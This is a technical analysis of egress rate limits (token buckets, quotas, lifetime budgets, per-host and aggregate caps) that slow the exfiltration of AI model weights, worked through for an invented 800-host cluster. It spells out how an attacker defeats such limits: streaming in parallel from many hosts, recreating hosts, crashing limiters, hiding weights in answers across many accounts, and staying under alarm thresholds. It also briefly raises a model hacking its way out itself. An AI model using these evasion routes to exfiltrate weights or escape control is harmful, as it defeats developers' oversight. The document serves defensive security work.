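# Per-host rate limits and aggregate egress budgets against distributed theft of model weights

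## Why outbound data is capped, and what the attacker is assumed to control

Egress limits cap how much data can leave the protected computing environment that holds an AI model. Developers use them to slow the theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it can do. The limits act on the last step of a theft, when an intruder who has already broken in must copy the weights to their own machine. They can slow this step because the weights file is so large.

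Weights are the part of an AI system most worth stealing. The US research organisation RAND (2024) points out that they embody everything expensive about training, including the data, the algorithmic work and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. A copy on other hardware also runs without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bases its case for guarding weights on this danger.

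### Why size helps

Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so capping a server's outbound data rate can make them very slow to steal. At 20,000 bytes a second, a server could send a password of perhaps 16 bytes in under a millisecond and a long email of 50,000 bytes in two and a half seconds. Any cap low enough to protect either would make the server useless. At the same rate, a 2-terabyte file (2 × 10^12 bytes) would take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. The developer would have that long to notice the theft, and would probably have replaced the model by the end of it. RAND draws a similar contrast between a company's model weights and its architecture, which a cap on volume does little to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

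A cap on outbound data is also practical only if legitimate output is small. A language model's customers receive text, at a few bytes per token (a word or piece of a word). A film-streaming company also has very large files, but its business is sending them to customers, so a cap tight enough to stop a thief would stop the service. The same is partly true of an AI model that produces video.

A thief may need to copy much less data than the full size of the weights. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, so a thief can leave the remaining precision behind. Many models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and RAND thinks that even a portion of such a model, say 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory,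 which shortens the three years above to about four months.

An intruder who can run code next to the weights can also compress them, probably by some constant factor, according to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2024 for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The intruder could shrink the file further by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the large one, and then steal the smaller model. But distillation would tie up many accelerators for a while, which Greenblatt thinks would be very hard to hide. RAND raises the more basic concern that limiting output may stop being workable at all if much smaller models become dangerous.

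### A serving cluster in numbers

*Hosts* are the servers that answer customers' requests. Each has its own network connection and usually carries several AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. A frontier model is often too big for one host, so the developer divides it into *shards*, one per host. A group of hosts that together hold one full copy is a *replica*. The hosts in a replica pass intermediate results to one another for every token, so the network between them has to be very fast. Links of 400 gigabits a second are common in recent AI clusters, and a single one moves 2 terabytes in 40 seconds. Throttling that network would slow the model itself. An intruder who can move freely within the cluster can therefore collect the whole model on any host they choose, so a useful cap has to apply to data leaving the cluster.

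The outbound connection carries far less data. Redwood Research outlines an inner data centre that holds the weights and generates tokens, and an outer one that serves customers and receives little from the inner one except finished text. RAND's protected area can be as small as one device or as large as a whole data centre. At its stricter security levels, RAND limits every connection between that area and the outside, including the developer's own offices.

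Consider an invented cluster with round figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 2 TB |
| Hosts | 800 |
| Hosts in each replica | 8 |
| Replicas | 100 |
| Shard on each host | 250 GB |
| Legitimate output of one host | 5,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each: 160 kbit/s, or 1.73 GB a day |
| Legitimate output of all hosts | 128 Mbit/s, or 1.38 TB a day |

The whole cluster produces 4 million tokens a second, and all of that text would fit down a good household broadband line. Yet in a day and a half the same line carries as many bytes as the model contains. (The figures count text alone. A real count would include packet headers, encryption overhead and the engineers' own connections.)

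### From proposal to practice

Greenblatt's post on limiting uploads refers to an earlier RAND report. Greenblatt describes the post's ideas as not that original and is unsure who came up with which. In the extreme version, the developer would cap the total data that the inference servers upload at a level low enough that an attacker in complete control of them could not get the weights out, but high enough for the servers to keep answering customers. Whether such a level exists depends on how much text a model produces in its working life, which Greenblatt guessed to be at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model itself. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25 percent that this could be done fairly cheaply, leaving thieves only physical routes, and about 60 percent that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

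RAND gives example limits on outbound data for two of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which corresponds to a class of attacker. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. One of its options for staff who run their own code beside the weights is an environment that limits total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. SL4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers. It enforces the limit in hardware across all connections combined, with 5 percent a year as the example. This figure is higher because it covers all output, while the SL3 figure covers only some interfaces. SL5 takes the weights off connected networks, except for production use. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research, and the 32 experts it interviewed disagreed about whether the measure was worthwhile. Some thought it incredibly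 useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections and disclosed more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit the rate of outbound traffic, and when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's announcement describes many of the other controls as established good practice and this one as more specific to model weights; the longer report calls it experimental. Anthropic also reported that, to impose the limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It described the controls as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, should those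 become necessary.

In the disclosure, Anthropic said it expected its rate limits to become low enough over time that an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. The description of the controls does not specify the rate, the period it covers, or whether the limit applies to a single host, a network or everything together.

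Later statements add little on those points. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable measures and dropped the word "preliminary". It claimed only that the controls make the theft of multi-terabyte weights more time-consuming and easier to detect. The next Risk Report, in August, still listed them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. That rule restricts where data may go but doesn't limit how much may go to permitted destinations. On airgapping, Anthropic's safety roadmap recorded doubts in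 May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but in October it recorded a plan to put inference systems into isolated environments in the near future.

Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, including Keri Warr, who works on security at Anthropic, write that Anthropic "has adopted upload limits". ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI has named "egress controls" among its defences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls that isolate riskier research workloads from the internet.

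None of these statements from either developer gives the level at which a cap takes effect. Publishing it would let an attacker stay just under it, and Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. As a result, nobody outside the companies can compare RAND's recommended figures of 1 and 5 percent with practice.

### What the attacker controls

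Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and insiders without standing access to the weights. State programmes that target the company specifically are out of scope. An analysis of egress limits has to assume a more successful intruder, because the limits only matter once the other defences have failed. Redwood Research assumes that the attacker has totally compromised the inference servers.

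We assume the attacker can run any program, with full privileges, on one of the 800 hosts, on several hundred, or on all of them. The attacker can then read any weights those hosts hold, rewrite the traffic they send, and switch off any software on them, including software that counts outgoing bytes. Because the attacker can disable any cap that a compromised host enforces on itself, the *limiter*, the device or program that counts outbound data and blocks or delays it, has to sit somewhere the attacker does not control.

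The attacker also has a receiver outside the cluster. If it is a rented server, blocking unknown destinations will probably stop the transfer. But it could also be a paying customer's account, to which the compromised hosts send pieces of the weights disguised as answers. Destination rules can't block that traffic because the cluster has to answer customers, so a limit on volume is one of the few defenses left.

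The attacker could also be an AI model. Alongside weight theft, Anthropic now lists the risk that its own models could hack their way out of its systems. A limiter that counts bytes works the same way whether the attacker is a person or a model.

The attacker is assumed not to steal the weights physically, for example by carrying off disks. Redwood Research lists some exotic forms of physical theft, such as hiding a small robot in the data centre during construction that later drills its way out with the data, and would consider it a big win if thieves had to resort to them. An attacker could also run the model unmonitored on the developer's own hardware without taking the weights. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, but still a serious problem. An egress cap only limits how much of the model's output the attacker can take away.

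### Each host, or the sum

Suppose the developer of the 800-host cluster sets a *per-host limit*, a cap on what each host may send regardless of the others, at exactly the normal 160 kbit/s. An attacker who controls one host and uses its entire output to send weights would need the three years calculated above, but one who does the same with all 800 would need about 35 hours. In practice, the developer would have to set the limit higher because requests arrive in bursts. If each host may send three times its average, the whole cluster may send three times its normal traffic, and the theft would take under 12 hours.

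An *aggregate budget* caps the total data that all hosts may send over a stated period. Random bursts on different hosts mostly don't coincide, so the developer can set the budget closer to the real total, and taking over more hosts doesn't give an attacker a larger budget. But someone has to measure the total at a point the attacker can't reach and divide the budget among legitimate customers. A per-host limit requires neither, which is much of its appeal.

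RAND's advice for SL3 includes both an aggregate cap and a per-account cap, which limits researchers' accounts rather than hosts. The aggregate cap of 1 percent a year allows at most 10 GB of a 1 TB model to leave annually. The same passage suggests that each approved researcher could receive a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. If all 50 accounts used their full quotas, 600 GB could leave in a year, compared with 10 GB under the aggregate cap.

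## Token buckets, quotas and lifetime budgets

A limit of 160 kbit/s is ambiguous unless it specifies the period over which traffic is measured. If that period is a millisecond, the limit allows 20 bytes, which is too few for a single packet. A limit measured over a year allows 631 GB, and a host that had sent nothing until December could send all of it in one afternoon.

Network equipment usually handles this with a *token bucket*, a limiter that allows a steady rate plus a bounded burst. It has two settings, a refill rate *r* in bytes per second and a depth *b* in bytes, and it stores a count of permits, each good for sending one byte. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) It works as follows:

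1. The bucket starts full, with *b* permits.
2. Every second the limiter adds *r* permits. When the bucket already holds *b*, any further permits go to waste.
3. When a packet of *L* bytes arrives, the limiter checks for *L* permits. If the bucket holds enough, the packet leaves and the limiter removes *L* permits. Otherwise the limiter holds the packet back or drops it, and removes nothing.

Suppose each host in the invented cluster has a bucket with *r* = 20,000 bytes a second, its normal output, and *b* = 1,000,000 bytes, or 50 seconds of normal output. (A real developer would set *r* somewhat above the average, because a queue behind a slower limiter grows without end.) One host then has two busy moments, and the limiter delays whatever exceeds the permits:

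| Time | Host wants to send | What leaves | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 700,000 bytes | 700,000 bytes | 300,000 |
| 10 s | 600,000 bytes | 500,000 bytes at once | 0 |
| 10 to 15 s | the remaining 100,000 bytes | 100,000 bytes, as permits arrive | 0 |
| 65 s | nothing | nothing | 1,000,000 |
| 100 s | nothing | nothing | 1,000,000 |

The host sends 1.3 million bytes in the first 15 seconds. This is the most it could send in that time, because it has only one full bucket and 15 refills of 20,000 bytes to draw on.

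The same reasoning covers any interval of length *t*, whenever it begins. The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start of the interval, and the limiter adds at most *r·t* more by the end. Each departing byte uses up a permit and the count never falls below zero, so at most *b + r·t* bytes can leave. This limit doesn't depend on what the host sends or why, so it holds even if an attacker controls the host, provided the attacker doesn't control the limiter too.

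### Where the guarantee comes from

The theory began as a way to bound delays in packet networks. Cruz (1987), in *A Calculus for Network Delay*, dropped the usual assumption that users' traffic follows a probability distribution. Cruz assumed only a "burstiness constraint", a ceiling on the data in any interval that depends on the interval's length, and studied a mechanism called regulation for enforcing it. In papers of 1991 Cruz wrote σ for the depth and ρ for the rate. Kordi Boroujeny, Mark and Ephraim, in *Stochastic Traffic Regulator for End-to-End Network Delay Guarantees*, restate the constraint as

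A(s, t) ≤ ρ(t − s) + σ for every s ≤ t,

where A(s, t) is the traffic between times s and t. They find it too pessimistic for managing delays, because a network planned around the worst case leaves much of its capacity idle, and they propose a probabilistic version instead. Against theft the pessimism is welcome. An attacker can choose the worst case.

It may seem that a limiter would have to check every possible interval. Cruz (1995), in *Quality of Service Guarantees in Virtual Circuit Switched Networks*, gives a shortcut that needs a single running number:

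W[t] = max(0, W[t − 1] + R[t] − ρ),

where R[t] is the traffic in time slot t. The traffic meets the constraint over all intervals exactly when W never exceeds σ. In bucket terms, W is the number of permits missing from a full bucket. The equivalence also protects honest users, since traffic that keeps to the bound always finds enough permits waiting. And it makes the limiter cheap: Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, puts the memory at 16 bytes per user, for the permit count and the time of the last refill.

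Real traffic comes in whole packets, which adds a small error. In Cruz's regulator, a packet may start to leave before the bucket has permits for all of it. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues give the overshoot as (1 − ρ/C)L, where L is the largest packet size and C is the link speed, so it is always less than L. With 1,500-byte packets, the total overshoot across 800 hosts is at most 1.2 MB.

*A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), avoids even that by requiring enough permits for the entire packet. The packet's size includes the internet-protocol header but not headers specific to one link. The same choice suits an egress limit, because link headers go no further than the next device.

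### Quotas and sliding windows

A *quota* caps the volume per fixed period, and the full amount returns when the next period starts. A quota of 1.73 GB a day per host allows the same yearly total as a limit of 20,000 bytes a second, but it allows much larger bursts around midnight. A host that has not used its day's quota can send 1.73 GB just before the reset and another 1.73 GB just after it, so almost 3.5 GB leaves within minutes. The token bucket would have released little more than 1 MB in that time.

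A quota of *Q* bytes every *T* seconds lets out at most *Q*(⌈*t/T*⌉ + 1) bytes in any interval of *t* seconds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is never more than a token bucket with rate *Q/T* and depth 2*Q* would allow. A daily quota therefore limits the long-run rate as well as a token bucket does, but it behaves like a bucket that holds two days' quota.

Customers' answers use up much of a busy host's daily quota before midnight, but the quota needs headroom. If the developer allows three times the normal volume, or 5.18 GB per host, ordinary service leaves 3.46 GB per host unspent at the end of each day. An attacker on all 800 hosts could send that just before midnight and the whole of the next day's quota just after, for a total of 6.9 TB. That is more than three copies of the model, and only the speed of the links would slow the transfer.

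The doubling happens however long the period is. If RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent a year means a calendar year, an attacker could take 5 percent on 31 December and another 5 percent on 1 January, for a total of a tenth, which is RAND's effective size.

A *sliding window* removes the reset by allowing no more than *Q* to leave in any period of *T* seconds. This takes more memory, because the limiter has to record when each item left and keep that record for *T* seconds. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan calculates 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for token buckets or fixed windows. A limiter on one host's daily 1.73 GB would have to log over a million packets. It could instead store one total per minute and accept an error of up to a minute's traffic.

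A sliding window still lets all of *Q* out in a single burst. A shallow token bucket is better for keeping traffic slow at every moment, and it uses far less memory. The example bucket never allows a burst of more than 1 MB, and over a full day it allows only 1 MB more than the sliding window.

### Rate and volume

All three limits replenish the host's allowance over time, so none of them stops an attacker who is willing to wait. With a token bucket, stealing *M* bytes takes (*M* − *b*)/*r* seconds. For 2 TB through one host, this is the three years calculated earlier. Halving *r* increases it to six years, but the time remains finite for any rate above zero.

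A *lifetime budget* caps the total volume that may leave for as long as the same weights are in use. It is a token bucket with a refill rate of zero, so the bound depends only on the bucket's depth and not on the time *t*. The table compares the four limits on a single host, with an arbitrary lifetime budget *V* of 100 GB.

| Limit on one host | Most that can leave in time *t* | At once | In one year | In ten years |
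|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, 20,000 bytes/s, depth 1 MB | *b + r·t* | 1 MB | 631 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Fixed quota, 1.73 GB a day | *Q*(⌈*t/T*⌉ + 1) | 3.46 GB | 632 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Sliding window, 1.73 GB in any 24 hours | *Q*⌈*t/T*⌉ | 1.73 GB | 631 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Lifetime budget | *V* | 100 GB | 100 GB | 100 GB |

Writers on model security argue from both duration and volume, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a claim about duration when it describes Greenblatt's upload limits as making theft take "prohibitively long". *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models' answers, argues from volume that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB, by any method. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out controls for the strictest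 of RAND's levels, calls for hardware that caps throughput to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. A throughput cap can do this only for a limited time, as the standard acknowledges by calling for limits that make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

A rate limit can replace a volume limit if the weights are retired soon enough and are worthless afterwards. In the example, one host at 20,000 bytes a second can leak 631 GB over a model's working life of one year. That is less than the full 2 TB but about three times RAND's effective size of a tenth, or 200 GB. It is also doubtful that the weights become worthless on retirement, since a model that was dangerous last year is probably still dangerous.

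Lifetime budgets have two weaknesses. First, they give no time to react. An attacker can leave the 100 GB untouched for months and then send it in 80 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s link. This is harmless if 100 GB of weights is useless, but the second weakness is that developers can only estimate how small a useful copy can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazeika which found that compression to about 1 bit per parameter, and perhaps less, is probably feasible for thieves who can retrain the model afterwards. If the 2 TB model uses 16 bits per parameter, compression to 1 bit shrinks it to 125 GB, which would fit within the 200 GB budget set by RAND's rule of a tenth. A developer can reduce both risks by putting a token bucket and a lifetime budget on the same link, so that at most the smaller of *b + r·t* and *V* can leave.

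The other weakness is that customer traffic also uses up the budget. Ordinary service would exhaust a lifetime budget of 2 TB for the whole cluster in about 35 hours. The developer could restart the budget by changing the weights, but doing so every second day would be impractical. A lifetime budget is much easier to maintain on connections that carry little legitimate data, such as engineers' remote sessions.

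### Delaying, dropping and raising an alarm

The limiter also needs a rule for traffic that exceeds the limit. Network engineers call a limiter a shaper if it delays the excess and a policer if it drops it. Many limiters do both. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) describes the standard model, a bucket with a fixed-size queue that holds excess packets and drops any that arrive when it is full.

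Cloud operators prefer to delay excess packets rather than drop them. He, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Low Latency Software Rate Limiters for Cloud Networks*, cite earlier findings that dropped packets badly hurt small transfers. They also found that delaying packets with Linux's standard software limiter added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a round trip that normally takes about 0.2. Their limits were in gigabits a second, but at 20,000 bytes a second the waits are far longer, as in the trace above, where the last 100,000 bytes took five seconds to leave. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, chose a token bucket that drops packets, because it decides immediately whether to forward each one and adds no queue.

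Whether the limiter delays or drops excess traffic matters a good deal to customers but very little to a thief, because delayed data still arrives and the sender can retransmit what was dropped. The bound of *b + r·t* holds either way.

A limiter that only raises an alarm and lets the excess traffic through does not cap the loss, which is the link speed multiplied by the time staff take to respond. At 10 Gbit/s, 2 TB leaves in 27 minutes.

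Alarms are more useful alongside a hard limit, and Heinanen and Guerin's marker shows one way to combine them. It has two buckets, and permits that overflow the first go into the second. The marker labels a packet green if the first bucket holds enough permits for it, yellow if only the second does, and red if neither does. The marker only labels packets, but its specification suggests that a service may discard red ones. A developer could forward green packets, forward yellow ones with an alarm, and drop red ones. With bucket depths of 1 MB and 4 MB, at most 5 MB + *r·t* could leave in time *t*, and staff would be alerted to any burst above the first megabyte.

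*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits and content quotas as ways to make large thefts "costly or detectable". An attacker who knows the rate limit can avoid detection by the limiter by sending steadily at just under *r*. The limiter then has nothing to delay, drop or report, so its only effect is to make the theft take longer.

### Why the buckets add up

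Suppose *N* hosts each have a bucket of rate *r* and depth *b*. In any interval of length *t* each can send at most *b + r·t*, so together they can send at most *N·b + N·r·t*, the same bound as for a single bucket of rate *N·r* and depth *N·b*. An attacker who controls all the hosts can reach this bound by letting every bucket fill and then sending from all of them at once.

The 800 example buckets therefore act as one bucket with a rate of 16 MB a second and a depth of 800 MB. The depth barely shortens the 35 hours calculated earlier, because a full bucket saves the thief only *b/r* seconds, which is 50 seconds for either one host or all 800.

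Raghavan and colleagues describe a billing problem in which separate limits also add up. A provider with ten hosting centres wants to hold one customer to 100 Mbit/s overall. If each centre enforces 100 Mbit/s separately, the customer can reach 1 Gbit/s. If each enforces 10 Mbit/s, the total is right, but a customer whose traffic is concentrated in one centre gets a tenth of what they paid for. Their solution makes the separate limiters act like one global bucket. Other designers make use of the sum. *Overbooking Microservices in the Cloud* (2019) adds up the bucket bounds of all of a cloud service's tenants and checks that the total fits within the service's capacity, which guarantees that it can serve every permitted request.

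Many small buckets restrict honest traffic more than one large bucket does, because a busy host can't use an idle neighbour's permits. Uta, Custura and colleagues (2019), in *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?*, observed this on a 12-machine cluster where each machine had its own bucket. During one database benchmark, a single machine ran out of permits and dropped from 10 Gbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, slowing the whole job while the other machines still had permits. An attacker who controls all the hosts can avoid this problem by spreading the theft evenly, so the extra strictness falls mostly on customers.

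Lifetime budgets also add up across hosts. If each of the 800 hosts may send 100 GB, the cluster may send 80 TB, which is enough for 40 copies of the model. To keep the total below a tenth of the model, each host's budget would have to be under 250 MB, which normal work would use up within three and a half hours.

### Saved bursts, replaced hosts and lost counts

A host gains little from a token bucket by staying silent to save up permits. After a week's rest it can send only 1 MB at once, because the bucket has discarded the other 12 GB of permits. Uta and colleagues measured this effect on Amazon's cloud in 2018 and 2019. They ran some virtual machines at full speed for a week and had others send for 5 or 10 seconds and then rest for 30. The intermittent senders were several times faster while sending, but all three patterns moved roughly the same amount of data over the week.

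If the permitted burst is too fast, a second bucket can slow it. Heinanen and Guerin's *A Two Rate Three Color Marker* (1999) adds a peak rate with its own, usually small, burst size. A host with a megabyte of unused allowance could then send that megabyte at no more than, say, 100,000 bytes a second, rather than at the full speed of the link.

Replacing the host is more dangerous. New buckets normally start full, as Heinanen and Guerin specify, so an attacker who can delete and recreate a host gets a fresh *b* each time. Doing this every *c* seconds raises the long-run rate from *r* to *r + b/c*. With the example's depth of 1 MB and a replacement every ten minutes, the rate rises by only 8 percent. With a bucket that held a day's allowance, the host could send 2.9 MB a second, 145 times the intended rate, and 2 TB would leave in eight days instead of three years.

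Uta and colleagues tested Amazon machines whose token buckets let them send at 10 Gbit/s for about ten minutes before the limit took hold, or about 750 GB for each new machine. Three new machines could have sent out the whole 2 TB model in that time. Amazon designed the limit to share bandwidth fairly among paying customers, so allowing such bursts was not a flaw.

Starting new buckets empty removes the attacker's gain from replacing hosts, and makes a legitimate new host wait at most 50 seconds for a full bucket. It doesn't help if the attacker can create *additional* hosts, since each one adds another *r*. Tying the bucket to a physical network port solves both problems, because software can't create ports. Quotas should also be tied to ports, or a new host should inherit its predecessor's used quota. A lifetime budget has to be attached to the weights, because a per-host budget would reset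 with every replacement.

A limiter can also lose its counts when it restarts. Guan's published pseudocode keeps the counts in memory and gives a user with no entry a full bucket, or a count of zero under a quota or sliding window. A restart that clears the memory would therefore refill every bucket at once. In the full design, which runs on several servers, Guan chose availability over consistent counts. That is sensible for a web service, where a few extra requests do no harm. When the limiter protects weights, however, traffic should stop while it is down, because an attacker could otherwise use the outage to copy them out.

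After a restart, a token bucket can safely start from empty. The true count can't have been lower, so the limit still holds, and customers lose less than a minute of service. A daily quota whose count was lost would have to be treated as spent until midnight, which could mean a day without service. A lifetime budget never resets, so the limiter has to keep its count in permanent storage. It could record the count in blocks, marking the next 100 MB as spent before forwarding any of it. A crash would then waste at most 100 MB of the budget and never grant any extra. But an attacker who could crash the limiter a thousand times would use up a 100 GB budget without stealing anything, and the service would have to stop.

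## How many slow streams defeat a per-host limit

A per-host limit slows each stream of stolen data, but an attacker who controls several hosts can run several streams at once. Suppose for now that any host can send any part of the model. (Each stores only its own shard, but it can fetch the rest over the fast internal network.) The attacker cuts the file into pieces, has each controlled host send one, and joins them at the receiving end. If *k* hosts have caps *r₁* to *rₖ*, sending a model of size *M* takes

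T = M / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ),

or *M*/(*k·r*) if every host has the same cap *r*.

Suppose the developer of the 800-host cluster sets each cap at 1 Mbit/s, about six times a host's normal output. This much headroom is realistic. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company Snowflake set the outbound bandwidth limit on each of its compute nodes at a multiple of a high percentile of measured traffic, so that very few jobs hit it. At 1 Mbit/s, one host can send 10.8 GB a day.

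| Hosts controlled | Piece sent by each | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 TB | 185 days |
| 7 | 286 GB | 26 days |
| 27 | 74 GB | 6.9 days |
| 186 | 10.8 GB | just under 24 hours |
| 300 | 6.7 GB | 15 hours |
| 800 | 2.5 GB | 5.6 hours |

Most of the time saved comes from the first few hosts. Going from 1 host to 27 shortens the theft from six months to a week, and adding the other 773 saves less than another week.

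The table assumes that the controlled hosts stop answering customers, which somebody would soon notice. If the attacker keeps the service running and uses only the spare 840 kbit/s on each host, the theft takes 220 days with one host and 6.6 hours with all 800, which is only an hour longer than in the table. If a tenth of the model is enough, as RAND advises developers to assume, all the times in the table shrink tenfold, to 18.5 days for one host and 33 minutes for 800.

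The hosts' combined egress limit is the sum of their individual limits, so the loosest one can contribute more than all the others together. A forgotten backup server with an uncapped 10 Gbit/s link adds as much to the total as 10,000 hosts capped at 1 Mbit/s each.

Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, in which an attacker compromises 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 2 TB model, each server sends 200 MB, which takes 27 minutes at 1 Mbit/s. This is their example of fast exfiltration, which ends before any human can intervene. In their intermediate regime, the leak lasts days or weeks, so an incident-response team has time to detect it and perhaps stop it. In the slow regime, it lasts months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete.

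Under the 1 Mbit/s cap, the theft falls in the slow regime with one compromised host, the intermediate regime with 27, and the fast regime with 800. A developer therefore can't say how long a per-host cap would delay the theft without assuming how many hosts the attacker will control. Rinberg and colleagues avoid that assumption by starting from total daily traffic, regardless of the number of servers. They calculate that an attacker could steal a 1 TB model in about a day through 1,000 GB of daily traffic if nobody checked the outputs. (They print "1000Gb", but at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days.)

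### Counting accounts instead of hosts

The same arithmetic applies at the receiving end. An attacker who disguises the weights as answers to customers needs accounts to receive them, and each account can plausibly receive only so much text a day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the theft time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

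Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and *s* is the share of output bits that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues call *c* the compression ratio and define it as the reduction in size, but they set it to 1/32. The formula works only if *c* is the fraction of the model that remains after compression.

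The formula is calibrated to a model similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. An average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and a tenth of those bits can carry hidden data. One account can therefore smuggle out 3,000 bytes a day. At that rate, even the compressed model would take about 100,000 years to steal.

Brown and colleagues assume the attacker uses at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, because they think a larger share would be easy to detect. With all 200,000 accounts, the theft takes 187.5 days if the attacker compresses the model and 6,000 days (over 16 years) if not.

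The largest networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has described are about a tenth of that size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude as training data. In one case, a proxy network (a service that resells access) ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. With 20,000 average accounts, the theft that Brown and colleagues describe would take a little over five years.

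Fraudulent accounts can be much more active than average ones, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each answer ran to 500 words, those accounts received about 1.5 billion words a day at the peak, compared with 1 billion for Brown and colleagues' 200,000 average users. Brown and colleagues' formula gives 125 days at the higher volume.

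Banning accounts may not reduce *N* for long either. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. These accounts all collected genuine answers rather than smuggled weights, so they are evidence only of how many accounts a determined organisation can obtain and how heavily it can use them.

A quota on each account has the same weakness as a cap on each host. In one of the test deployments in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), each access key had a quota of 15 requests a minute, so a client with 40 keys could make up to 600 requests a minute.

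If the weights can leave only as answers to customers, the per-host cap and the per-account quotas both apply, and whichever allows less total traffic limits the speed of the theft. Under the 1 Mbit/s cap, the 800 hosts can together send 8.64 TB a day. Suppose the attacker has 20,000 accounts, and a limiter outside the attacker's control allows each one 10 MB a day. Together the accounts can receive only 200 GB a day, so the theft takes at least ten days, however many hosts take part. If the attacker can send data to a rented server instead, the account quotas no longer limit the theft.

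### Lowering the cap

The developer could tighten the per-host cap until even an attacker who controls every host needs 185 days. The 800 hosts would then have to share the 1 Mbit/s that one host was allowed before, which leaves 1.25 kbit/s for each. That is 156 bytes, or about 39 tokens, a second instead of the usual 5,000 tokens, so the cap would block more than 99 percent of the service's normal output.

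The tightest per-host cap that lets every host do its normal work is the normal output of 160 kbit/s, and it would still allow the 35-hour theft calculated earlier. An aggregate budget has to let the same customer traffic through, so on its own it couldn't guarantee 185 days for this cluster either. But it could be much tighter than the per-host caps of 1 Mbit/s, which add up to over six times the cluster's normal traffic.

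The developer could also reduce what the hosts need to send. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing a model's thinking tokens (the text it generates while working towards an answer) before the response leaves the protected area. If thinking made up 90 percent of the example's output, each host would still need 16 kbit/s after the removal, about 13 times the required cap. The standard applies its hard cap to the total outbound flow from the protected area rather than to each host.

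A more accurate limiter wouldn't help much. Snowflake's limiter keeps traffic within 2 percent of the set rate, according to Sharma and colleagues, and an error of that size changes the 185-day figure by less than four days.

Per-host caps also give less protection as the service grows. If the developer adds another 800 hosts with the same cap, an attacker who controls the whole cluster can steal the weights in 2.8 hours instead of 5.6. To keep the time at 5.6 hours, the developer would have to halve every host's cap.

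### Compromising many hosts at once

Perhaps an attacker will rarely control hundreds of hosts, because every extra host is another chance to get caught. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed chance *p* per day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With their value of 0.1 percent a day, a theft lasting 187.5 days succeeds 83 percent of the time, and one lasting 6,000 days succeeds about once in 400 attempts. They acknowledge that their model doesn't account for how more activity by the attacker might make detection more likely.

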